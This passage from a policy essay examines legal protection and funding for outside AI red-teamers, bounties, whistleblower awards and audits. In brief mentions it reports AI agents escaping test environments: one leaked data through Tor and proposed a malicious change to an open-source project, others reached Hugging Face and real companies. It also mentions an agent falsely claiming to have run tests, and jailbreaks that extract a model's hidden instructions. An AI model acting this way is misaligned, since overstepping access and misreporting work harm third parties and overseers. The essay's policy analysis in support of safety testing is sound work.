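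Account bans are the best-documented risk. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public-interest research. The paper withholds most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity. In the one case it describes, Midjourney banned an artist who had found that its image generator plagiarized other people's work. The artist opened two more accounts to finish the project, and Midjourney banned those too and kept the subscription fees.

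Lawsuits are a less immediate threat than bans. Longpre and colleagues cite legal threats against ordinary security researchers, but name no developer that had sued someone for testing a model's safety. Fear of a ban or a lawsuit can still change what people study. Researchers told Longpre and colleagues that they had chosen milder subjects to avoid trouble, which suggests that weapons would be among the first subjects they dropped.

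### The 2024 proposal

Longpre and colleagues want developers to make two promises. The first is a legal safe harbor, in which a developer would agree not to sue anyone who does good-faith research under its disclosure policy. The developer would treat the research as authorized under computer-crime law, bring no copyright claim for bypassing its protections, and waive any terms of service that forbid the work. If someone else sued the researcher, the developer would make it known that the research was done in good faith.

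Under the technical safe harbor, the developer would review applications for access independently and promptly, reinstate anyone it had suspended by mistake, and make reasonable efforts not to penalize the accounts of good-faith researchers. It would also agree not to restrict research merely because the results might hurt the company.

In return, researchers would have to limit their tests to the systems the policy covers, report flaws promptly, and keep details secret for an agreed period, usually 90 days. If they came across other people's data, they would have to stop, report it, and delete their copies.

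To keep impostors out, a university or nonprofit could approve researchers, give them access through its own account, and take responsibility for any misuse. Or researchers could register their names and the subjects and dates of their tests in advance. When an account triggered an alarm, the developer would check whether its owner had registered and whether the forbidden requests matched the registered tests. A suspended researcher could appeal to an independent reviewer, who would decide within perhaps 30 days.

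Registration works well for planned research, but it doesn't protect someone who finds a problem by accident. The biologist in Report A had no plan to register, and under the proposal a developer could suspend an unregistered account immediately. A developer could fix this by also protecting people who report a problem within a few days of finding it.

### What did companies promise?

The proposal includes a survey of seven companies (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere), none of which offered full legal protection for safety research. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had safe harbors for traditional security research, but Anthropic and Meta reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide who was acting in good faith. Such a promise gives testers little protection in a dispute, because the company they are criticizing decides whether it applies. Cohere allowed deliberate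 attacks on its model if testers immediately reported any forbidden output.

The survey found that only Google and Inflection explained to users, even in general terms, why they had blocked something, and that OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney had an appeals process. OpenAI widened its safe harbor to include academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the proposal, though Longpre and colleagues thought its scope was still unclear.

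The survey describes early 2024. Since then, companies have invited participants in bounties such as OpenAI's for biology and Anthropic's for hacking to attempt jailbreaks that ordinary terms forbid. This protects those participants, but not people who want to study something else or who refuse a confidentiality agreement.

In January 2026 HackerOne (2026) published the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard statement that any organization can adopt. It builds on the company's 2022 statement for security research, according to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing*. CyberScoop reported that the new statement also covers researchers who study unintended behavior and outputs. A shared text saves finders from comparing a dozen policies, but it protects them only if the developer has adopted it, so they should check the developer's own policy before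 starting.

### American computer-crime law

The main US law on hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. It punishes people who access a computer without authorization or exceed their authorized access, and lets some victims sue. For years prosecutors and companies argued that breaking a website's terms could by itself violate the Act.

The Supreme Court rejected much of that argument in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A Georgia police sergeant had taken money to look up a license plate in a police database that he was allowed to use only for police work. The Court compared access to a gate that is either up or down. The database was open to him, so the Court held that he had not exceeded his access, even though his purpose was improper.

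By that reasoning, the law usually doesn't seem to prohibit jailbreaks. A customer who tricks a chatbot into answering a forbidden question is still using a model they are allowed to use. A prompt that gets the chatbot to reveal another customer's files is much more like opening a closed gate. But the Court left open whether a gate must be technical or can also be a contract term, so a developer could still argue that its usage policy counts as a closed gate.

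Testers face more legal risk if they return after a ban. In 2016 a federal appeals court held that the company Power Ventures had broken the law by continuing to access Facebook after Facebook told it to stop. An AI company might make the same argument against a banned tester who opens a second account.

Since 2022 the Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. To qualify, researchers must access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, try to avoid harming anyone, and use what they learn mainly to improve security or safety. But the policy gives researchers no right they can enforce in court, and it doesn't bind state prosecutors or stop private lawsuits. A later administration could also withdraw it.

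It also covers only security flaws. Report B concerns security, but an agent's false claim about running tests and a chatbot's knowledge of virology may not. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, the department has said it is exploring protection for people who disclose AI flaws. It could extend its definition to dangerous capabilities and deceptive behavior, which Longpre and colleagues include in theirs.

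### The copyright dispute

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions. In the 2024 round, researchers asked for an exemption to study harmful output from generative AI, arguing that the law discouraged them from getting around account checks and other safeguards.

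Opponents replied that the wording was broad enough to cover products such as Blu-ray players, and that it was too early to make rules for such a new technology (Federal Register, 2024). The Librarian denied the exemption, but mostly for a reason that helps testers.

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) concluded that the law probably doesn't forbid these testing techniques. A safeguard that lets through an almost endless variety of prompts doesn't control access the way a password does, and the model processes a jailbreak prompt like any other. The Office also found that opening a new account with valid credentials is not circumvention. It worried that an exemption would wrongly imply that anyone it didn't cover was breaking the law.

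The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which the Copyright Office must consult, disagreed with the Office on one point. The agency thought using a jailbreak to extract a model's hidden instructions could count as circumvention, and it supported an exemption.

The two agencies also disagreed about whether the law was deterring anyone. The Office found no example of anyone abandoning a project because of section 1201, and said the paper by Longpre and colleagues gave none. It pointed to researchers who had tested jailbreaks on OpenAI's, Microsoft's and Google's chatbots without reported trouble. Those researchers had limited their work on Baidu's chatbot because Baidu suspends accounts, which a copyright exemption would not have prevented.

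The Office was probably right about the main cause, but it set a demanding standard of proof, because people who drop a project over legal worries seldom publish anything about it. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that their sample leaves out people who were deterred. The evidence suggests that testers mostly fear losing their accounts, but it doesn't show how many others were deterred from starting.

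Testers can now cite the Office's opinion if a company threatens them under section 1201, though a court could disagree with it. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that breaking encryption for research unrelated to security probably remains illegal. A bounty can add to the legal risk because it is a financial gain, and willful circumvention for private financial gain can be a crime. A program that wants finders to break encryption should therefore give them explicit permission first.

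Petitions for new exemptions in the next copyright round were due on August 24, 2026, and supporters' first comments are due on December 7, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). The Librarian and the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Office, have said that AI research needs attention from Congress because a copyright procedure is poorly suited to settling the issue.

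### Is it a crime to keep the answer?

Laws on dangerous information vary by country. In the US, a federal law, 18 U.S.C. 842(p), makes it a crime to teach someone to make a weapon of mass destruction, or to distribute information about making one, if the person intends it to be used for a violent federal crime or knows that the recipient intends to use it for one. A biologist who sends transcripts to a developer as a warning has no such intent. The law also doesn't punish merely having the transcripts.

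British law is stricter. Section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it a crime, punishable by up to 15 years in prison, to collect or possess information likely to be useful to a terrorist, even if the tester has no terrorist purpose. A reasonable excuse is a defense, and since 2019 the law has said that this includes academic research and journalism. A university virologist could probably rely on this defense, but a freelance bounty hunter would have to persuade a court that looking for a reward is also a reasonable excuse.

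Sending the transcripts to a payer can create legal risk for the payer too, because the payer then has them as well. A charity in Britain that collects reports about weapons would need legal advice before opening any of them. This is another good reason for testers to send a short notice first and leave the transcripts where they are.

### Europe's code and Britain's hacking law

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives outside evaluators one of their clearest protections. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to give some independent evaluators free access to their most capable models after release. They also agree not to retaliate against those evaluators, legally or technically, for testing the models and publishing the results.

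An evaluator loses this protection by deliberately disrupting the service, misusing personal data, creating a serious risk to public safety, or using the findings to threaten someone. The evaluator must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, but the company can't normally use it to delay publication for more than 30 business days. The delay can be longer if publishing would materially increase the danger.

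The code includes both halves of the proposal by Longpre and colleagues, and its limit on delay is better than the open-ended secrecy of many bounties. But it is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it in 2025. It also seems to protect only evaluators whom a company has admitted, so it probably wouldn't protect the biologist in Report A, who was using an ordinary account.

Britain's Computer Misuse Act, passed in 1990, has no defense for good-faith research. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at adding one for people who find and report vulnerabilities. Until testers have that defense, permission from the system's owner matters even more in Britain than in the United States, where prosecutors at least have a published policy of restraint.

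### A legal way to test for illegal images

Britain has gone further with child-abuse images, which are illegal to make or keep, even for testing. The Home Office minister David Hanson wrote in November 2025, in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, that companies were "legally blocked" from testing whether their models would produce such images, or faced significant legal risk in doing so, and therefore couldn't tell when a safeguard had failed.

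The government responded with a clause in the Crime and Policing Bill letting ministers create defenses for testers they authorize. The version it moved in the House of Lords, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, covers tests of whether a tool was built to make prohibited material or could be used to make it. It also covers extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. Ministers could authorize AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, according to the government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*.

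A minister told the Lords that Parliament would have to approve the regulations, that testers would face strict safeguards, and that breaking the conditions of their authorization could become a crime (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025).

The bill became law in April 2026 as the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). The act also creates an offense of making, possessing or supplying a tool designed to produce child-abuse images, punishable by up to five years in prison, though the offense had not taken effect by August. There are defenses for preventing crime and for the work of the intelligence services and the regulator Ofcom. None is specifically for research, so a tester without authorization would have to prove that the work was meant to prevent crime.

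Lawmakers could use the same method for weapon information. A statute can protect testers from prosecution, which no developer can do, and it could set conditions on where they work, what they may keep and when they must destroy it. But ministers choose the testers, and they might pick only large companies and familiar charities, leaving out people whose findings would embarrass the government or its suppliers. An independent body should decide on applications instead, giving reasons and allowing a right of appeal.

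Advance authorization also can't protect people who find something by accident. US law gives a narrow defense to someone who has fewer than three child-abuse images and promptly destroys them or reports them to the police. A similar rule for weapon information could protect anyone who reports a dangerous answer within seven days, shows it to nobody else and follows instructions about storing or deleting it. This rule would cover the biologist's first few transcripts, but not a collection the biologist had spent months building.

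### What a company's promise can't do

A developer can waive its own right to sue. It can also make a criminal case harder to bring by giving testers permission, because authorized access to a computer usually isn't a crime. But it has to give permission in advance. In the Uber case, the appeals court rejected the argument that a company could authorize a break-in after the fact.

A developer can't waive other people's rights. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, OpenAI couldn't have excused the intrusion, because the computers belonged to Hugging Face. Likewise, a bounty's rules, however generous, can't excuse a finder whose agent breaks into a third party's server. A cloud company that hosts the developer's model may also have its own terms.

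Prosecutors act for the public and aren't parties to the promise. A developer can tell them that a tester behaved well, and they may listen, but the developer can't make illegal material legal to keep. Longpre and colleagues therefore ask governments for clear guidance and, where needed, statutory protection.

A program's rules should state plainly that others can still take legal action, because a finder who reads "we will not take legal action" may easily think that nobody will. The payer could also set aside money for a lawyer in case someone else sues a finder who followed the rules. If one finder in 500 needed $50,000 of legal help, the average cost would be $100 a finder, which is small compared with most of the rewards.

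### Where should protection stop?

Legal protection clearly shouldn't cover someone who breaks into a hospital to show what a model can do, or someone who uses a model's instructions to make a pathogen. Harder cases resemble honest work up to a certain point, and the rules should specify that point.

A finder who gets weapon instructions from a model should keep legal protection for the answer that first revealed the problem, but not for later work to make the answer more complete, test it in a laboratory or pass it on to people who don't need it. If the payer tells a finder on Tuesday to stop and the finder asks 40 more questions on Wednesday, only Wednesday's work should lose protection. If one mistake ended protection for everything, a finder who had made one would have a reason to hide the original discovery.

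Protection should cover the developer's own systems and any test network it provides. If an agent escapes despite reasonable precautions, the tester should keep the developer's protection if they shut the agent down, warn the owner of any system it reached and report what happened. That owner can still make a claim. Anthropic's tests reached real companies by accident, so it would be unfair to treat every similar mistake by an outsider as bad faith.

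HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* excludes research done for extortion, but a disclosure deadline can sound like a threat. A useful test is whether the finder would publish the same information on the same date whether or not they are paid. "I will publish in 90 days" is ordinary disclosure, while "I will publish on Friday unless you send $100,000" is extortion, even if the flaw is real. Asking what a report is worth under the published rules is not extortion.

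A researcher may retrain a copy of an open model to lie and then study how hard the lie is to detect. This is legitimate work if the researcher discloses the retraining. Legal protection should end when someone presents the altered copy as the public model, or when an insider plants a flaw for a friend to report, because both deceive whoever pays the reward. Someone who honestly misreads a result should keep the protection and lose only the reward.

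If a developer and a finder disagree about whether the finder acted in good faith, an outside expert should decide. The developer should have to show what the finder did wrong, because the developer has the logs and the finder may have only a few screenshots.

### Would criminals use a safe harbor?

The main objection to protecting testers is that criminals would claim to be researchers. A developer that had promised not to ban researchers might hesitate to close a dangerous account, and a court might struggle to disprove the claim.

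Longpre and colleagues reply that their legal safe harbor protects people based on their conduct, whatever they call themselves. Anyone who claims it would have to show afterward that they had followed the rules, and anything already illegal would stay illegal. This is convincing for lawsuits. The terms of service are unlikely to deter someone planning a biological attack, but they may well deter a cautious academic.

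The argument is less convincing for account bans, which can stop an attacker immediately. A review that finds bad faith a month later comes too late if the attacker already has the answer. Longpre and colleagues accept that the risks need more study, and that distinguishing researchers from criminals is the difficult part of the technical safe harbor.

A developer can reduce this risk by protecting testers' accounts without weakening its safeguards. It can run registered testers' requests through the same classifiers as everyone else's and promise only that being blocked won't lead to a permanent ban. For the most dangerous subjects, it can also suspend flagged accounts immediately and review them quickly. Suppose it flags 40 honest testers and 2 attackers. If it leaves their accounts open during a 30-day review, the attackers get up to 60 days of combined use. If it suspends all 42 accounts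 and finishes the review in 3 days, the attackers get no use during the review, and each honest tester loses 3 days.

Suspending testers' accounts seems a fair tradeoff when they ask questions about weapons. It would be a poor rule for tests of deceptive behavior, because an attacker learns little from an agent's false report of its work and a suspension can ruin a long experiment. The developer should leave those testers' accounts open unless it has other evidence of misuse.

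## What should governments pay for?

A developer that promises not to sue or ban outside testers still has no duty to pay them, and for some findings it has good reason not to. Suppose restricting a chatbot in response to a biologist's report would prevent an average of $10 million of harm but cost the developer $2 million in sales. Most of that harm would fall on other people, and the developer would bear only about $200,000 of it, through lawsuits and a damaged reputation. The developer would lose $1.8 million overall by acting on the report, and might prefer never to receive it, even though the public as a whole, including the developer, would be $8 million better off.

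A government could pay for that report. It has a weaker case for paying for ordinary jailbreaks, because developers already buy those. If taxpayers paid instead, companies could close their own programs and leave others to test their safeguards. Public money does the most good when it pays for capability findings, comparisons between companies' models, and warnings that a developer would rather not hear.

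### Four ways to spend the money

| Instrument | What earns the money | If the search finds nothing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open bounty | A result | The finder gets nothing | People may manufacture results or build attacks |
| Contract with vetted testers | Time and skill | The tester still gets paid | Testers may look only where the contract tells them to |
| Research grant with model access | A promising plan | The researcher still gets paid | Slow, and the results may arrive after the model has changed |
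| Whistleblower award | Evidence that leads to a penalty | The whistleblower gets nothing | A true warning earns nothing if nobody broke a law |

Contracts suit work that needs dangerous material or a model without safeguards, because the payer can choose the people and supervise the work. Grants suit research on things nobody yet knows how to test, such as deceptive behavior in long tasks. Bounties bring in people the government has never heard of, but a bounty that pays only for success also gives them the strongest reason to fake results. A government that offers one should keep the rewards modest and reproduce every result itself.

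### Britain buys tests

In late 2024 the UK's AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, offered what it called a bounty on dangerous capabilities, which paid people to build tests rather than to report dangers. Applicants first submitted a design. Those whose designs were accepted received £2,000 for computing costs, and a finished test that met the criteria would usually earn £3,000 to £15,000. The institute expected to pay £100 to £200 per hour of work, which implies roughly 30 to 75 hours for each test.

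Reviewing designs first is a good rule to copy, because the institute could turn down a hazardous idea before anybody built it. The program also openly paid people to create agent scaffolding, the tools and prompts that help a model carry out long tasks. This was reasonable because a test with poor tools underestimates what a model can do, but better scaffolding also makes a model more useful to criminals. The buyer should keep scaffolding private unless something equally good is already public.

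Britain also gives grants. The institute offered up to £200,000 for research on AI's wider risks to society, and in March 2025 the UK government announced a £5 million Challenge Fund for research on AI security. The institute also signs contracts for some of its testing. A notice on Find a Tender, the government's procurement site, describes a contract for research and evaluations, with 70% of the weight on quality, 20% on price and 10% on social value. The government awarded it without advertising it first, which saves time but gives unknown firms no chance to bid.

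As a trusted partner of the developers, the AI Security Institute has access that no bounty hunter could get, and its staff can turn off a model's filters to see what the model can do without them. This kind of testing can go wrong. On July 28, 2026, the institute's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, found that it had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project, and stopped all related tests. A freelancer running the same experiment at home would probably have had no such monitoring, which is a strong argument for keeping the most dangerous work under contract.

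British officials still see a use for bounties. The institute and the National Cyber Security Centre broadly welcomed OpenAI's and Anthropic's programs for finding ways around safeguards, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*.

### American prizes and European contracts

The US government has more experience with open bounties, mostly for ordinary software. In the Defense Department's 2016 *Hack the Pentagon* program, more than 1,400 people signed up, and participants found 138 valid flaws in public websites. The program cost about $150,000, and roughly half of that went to the finders. Ash Carter, then defense secretary, estimated that a security firm would have charged over $1 million for similar work. The department could check each flaw and then fix it, two advantages that a buyer of capability findings usually lacks.

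The Pentagon later ran a crowdsourced test of chatbots for military medicine, in which more than 200 clinicians and health analysts produced over 800 findings of possible flaws and biases. Their medical knowledge mattered more than hacking skill, just as biological knowledge would in a bounty for reporting dangerous biological capabilities.

America's largest recent prize in this area rewarded defensive tools. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, gave $8.5 million to the top three teams in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. The finalists' systems found 54 flaws that the organizers had planted in real software and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that were already in the software. Scoring repairs as well as discoveries is a sensible way to limit harm, because a team that builds only an attack tool can't win.

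The US relies on government testers for dangerous capabilities. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an executive order of June 2, 2026, set up a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability. Developers can voluntarily give the government access to the strongest models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The order also directed the budget office to look for existing grant money for AI tools that find flaws, but it created no rewards for outside finders.

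Government testers may face political pressure. Staff at the Commerce Department's testing center, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, have been reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). An administration that wants American companies to win customers may not welcome bad news about their models. Outside finders are therefore a useful check on government testers as well as on developers.

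The European Union also prefers contracts. In 2025 the European Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with AI safety, including tests for weapons risks, hacking and loss of control. The buyer is the Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose models, so a worrying result would go directly to a body that can act on it.

### A share of the penalty

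Whistleblower awards give an insider a financial reason to speak. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, runs the best-known program. Anyone can send the SEC a tip, and if it contains original information and leads to a case with more than $1 million in penalties, the sender receives between 10% and 30% of what the SEC collects. By September 2024 the program had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people. The largest award, in 2023, was nearly $279 million.

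Large awards attract many unproductive tips. The SEC received 24,980 tips in the 2024 fiscal year, and two people sent more than 14,000 of them. Over the life of the SEC's whistleblower program, fewer than one tip in a hundred has led to an award. Some of the others may have been true but concerned a small violation or something outside the SEC's powers. The SEC can permanently bar people from the program if they keep filing frivolous claims for awards.

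Research on similar programs suggests that rewards don't necessarily lower the quality of reports. The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. In health care, where employees who expose fraud against the government can collect a share of the money, employees revealed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. They found no sign that the money produced more frivolous lawsuits. But British financial regulators decided against offering rewards in 2014 because they saw no evidence that the American system brought in more or better reports. The American study has the better evidence, but it concerns fraud, which usually leaves invoices and emails that a court can examine. A claim that a model gives dangerous help with virology is much harder to check.

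### Does a share reward waiting?

If a whistleblower's award grows with the penalty, they can profit by waiting to report while the harm grows. At the SEC, a whistleblower who waits risks a rival reporting first, and the agency can cut the award for unreasonable delay. In 2015 it paid over $325,000 to a former employee of an investment firm and said the award would have been higher if the person had reported before leaving.

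But the SEC can't cut an award below 10% of the penalty. Suppose an insider could report a violation today, when the penalty would be $5 million, and earn the maximum 30%, or $1.5 million. If the penalty grows to $20 million in a year, the minimum award is $2 million. The insider can then expect to earn more by waiting, unless the chance that somebody else reports first is more than 25%. In general, if the penalty more than triples, a small chance that somebody else reports first isn't enough to make the insider hurry.

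Nobody knows how often people delay for this reason. The former employee in the 2015 case may instead have been afraid of being fired. But with AI, even an honest insider who reports promptly could earn nothing, because the most valuable warning comes before anyone gets hurt and perhaps before anyone breaks a law. The penalties may also be too small. California's SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation, so the penalty for a single violation would not exceed the SEC's threshold.

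A better award for reporting AI dangers would be a sum set by how serious the danger was when the insider first learned of it, reduced for each month the insider waits to report it. Governments should pay it even if the developer owes no penalty.

### Insiders, outsiders and the bills

An insider may know how many test runs failed, what managers decided about them, and whether the company's published account is true. An outsider usually has only their own conversations with the model. But the insider risks their career by reporting. Suppose an engineer earns $400,000 a year and has an even chance of losing two years' pay if they report. Their expected loss is $400,000, which an award of a few thousand dollars won't cover. An outsider doesn't face that loss, so a $400,000 award would strongly tempt them to fake a finding.

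Outsiders can also earn SEC awards, for instance by working out from public records that a company is lying to investors. None of the three sample reports would qualify, because a chatbot's knowledge of virology doesn't violate securities law. An employee might qualify by reporting that their company told investors about safety tests it never ran.

Legislators have concentrated on protecting AI whistleblowers and have mostly not offered to pay them. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and it went to a Senate committee. The bill would forbid companies to retaliate against employees and contractors who report AI security flaws or violations, but it offers no award. SB 53 protects some employees who work on catastrophic risks. In Europe, the AI Office has a confidential channel for reporting breaches of the EU's AI Act, also without rewards.

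Protecting whistleblowers should come first, because an award that arrives years later does little to help someone who has just lost a job. Public bounties should exclude insiders, so insiders need a separate program that examines how they obtained their evidence.

### When the state wants the flaw for itself

A government that pays for reports may also want to use them. Its spies and soldiers need flaws in other countries' software, and they can't use a flaw once the vendor has heard of it and fixed it.

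The US decides such cases through its Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which officials from several agencies discuss whether to tell the vendor or keep the flaw secret. OODA Loop, a security publication, suggests that the Treasury, Commerce and Homeland Security departments tend to favor disclosure, while the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are more likely to favor secrecy. The agencies had no common process until 2010. The government's stated policy since 2017 has been to disclose in most cases.

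The number of flaws the government keeps is secret. Fortune (2016) reported that the researcher Jason Healey had used interviews, public documents and budgets to estimate that the National Security Agency (NSA) held only dozens, while many people assumed it held hundreds or thousands. The government later disclosed that it had released 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year, but not how many it had kept.

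Opinions of the process differ. *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* calls it "a good process for a critical function". The Century Foundation, an American think tank, concluded in 2017 that it wasn't working. By then a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had leaked NSA attack tools, and criminals and foreign states had begun using them. The two views may both be right, since the government may well choose sensibly which flaws to keep and still do great damage if someone steals them. RAND's low estimate of how often outsiders find the same flaw isn't reassuring here, because a thief doesn't need to find it independently.

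Since September 2021, China has required companies that sell network products there to tell the industry ministry about a flaw within two days of learning of it. The same rule forbids people to share unpublished flaws with foreign organizations other than the product's maker. Late that year, an engineer at Alibaba's cloud company reported the Log4Shell flaw to the American foundation that maintains the affected software. The ministry then suspended a partnership with the company for six months because it hadn't told the ministry promptly. Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso found in a 2023 study for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, that reports to the ministry also reach China's intelligence service. The rule also encourages companies to pay bounties, so a company can reward someone for helping it fix a flaw and then have to report that flaw to a state that may want to exploit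 it.

### Gold Eagle

The executive order of June 2026 told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse that finds and checks software flaws and coordinates repairs. The Treasury had to consult the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian networks. The clearinghouse opened on July 14 as Gold Eagle. It can't order a company to repair a flaw, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026), and when it opened, the government had not explained how it would protect sensitive data.

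Participation in Gold Eagle is voluntary, an important difference from China's rule. The Treasury is also a better host for it than the NSA, since the Treasury has little use for attack tools and many banks to protect. But the law firm Steptoe lists the NSA's director among the clearinghouse's members. Nothing in the order stops an agency from using a submitted flaw before the vendor has fixed it, so a finder would have to trust the government not to. GovCIO's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* reports that the project depends on whether industry trusts it enough to share findings. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026), experts said the government had promised too much, though they thought Gold Eagle could help organizations decide what to fix first.

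Gold Eagle would suit the software flaws in Report B, but the order gives it no role in judging jailbreaks or what a model can do. Findings about those reach the government by other routes. For example, Anthropic has promised both to take part in the clearinghouse and to notify officials of significant jailbreaks.

The conflict of interest is greatest for the capability claim in Report B. An intelligence agency that learns a model is unusually good at finding flaws may want to use the model and resist any restriction on it. Agencies have less reason to want Report A's transcripts, though they could classify them and prevent anyone outside the government from learning that a problem exists.

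A government that pays for reports should promise in writing to use them only for defense, to pass each one within a few days to whoever can fix the problem, and to let an inspector from outside the intelligence agencies check that it keeps these promises. Finders who don't believe these promises should be able to collect the same reward through a private coordinator.

### Who should hold the money?

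A program can also avoid depending on either the developers or the intelligence agencies, if its money comes from somewhere they don't control.

| Source of money | Who could cut it off | Other problem |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' voluntary contributions | Any developer that dislikes a finding | Members may expect a say in what gets tested |
| Compulsory industry levy | The legislature | Needs a law |
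| General taxation | The government of the day | The government also buys and promotes AI |
| Donations | The donors | Usually small, and donors may own shares in developers |
| Penalties | Nobody directly | No money arrives until somebody breaks the law |

Voluntary funds are the easiest to start and to stop. The Internet Bug Bounty, which paid for curl's rewards, stopped taking submissions in March 2026. A levy is more reliable. The US already funds the board that oversees public companies' auditors mainly through a fee those companies must pay, so a company can't punish the board by withholding money.

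The cost would be small. A levy of 0.02% on combined annual revenue of $150 billion would raise $30 million. About $8 million of this could pay for the coordinator that O'Brien and colleagues proposed, and $3.8 million for two uplift trials as large as the one by Hong and colleagues. The remaining $18.2 million could buy about 600 discoveries a year at $30,000 each, the cost in the earlier example of a fee with a small bonus. That is far more than the available qualified reviewers could assess.

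The levy should depend on a company's revenue, not on how many findings concern its models. Otherwise each valid report would raise the company's bill and give it another reason to dispute reports. Developers could advise the fund on technical questions but shouldn't choose what it tests or whom it pays.

### The accord's auditors

On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI promised President Trump that outsiders would check their work, under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's four layers: controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a committee of independent directors that receives everyone's reports. The accord is voluntary, though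 Trump called it morally binding.

The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by December 31, 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for the controls by January 31, 2027. The auditors may therefore start work before the standards exist. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

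The auditors also have no rules to follow. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who may act as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's controls and then judge them, or agree to leave the largest risks out of its review. The objection is sound, though Desai's firm sells such audits and would gain from stricter entry rules. Another auditor, in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), adds that rules would keep careful auditors from losing business to careless ones. Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds want the government to go further and require independent testing, according to Johnson (2026) in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*.

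Even excellent audits couldn't replace bounties. An auditor examines the controls a company says it has, so the audit will miss a danger that isn't on the company's list of risks, which an outside expert may notice. Auditors who work for the company also want to keep it as a client, while most finders will never deal with it again.

But auditors can see things that finders can't, including unreleased models, failed test runs and the reports a company turned down. They could help keep companies honest about bounties by having experts regrade a random sample of, say, 50 rejected reports. If the experts would have accepted ten, about a fifth of the company's rejections were probably wrong. Auditors could also read the confidentiality agreements, look for payments above the published maximum, and count how many people seriously searched before the company announced that nobody had found a universal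 jailbreak. They should send the results directly to the directors' committee, and the company should publish them.
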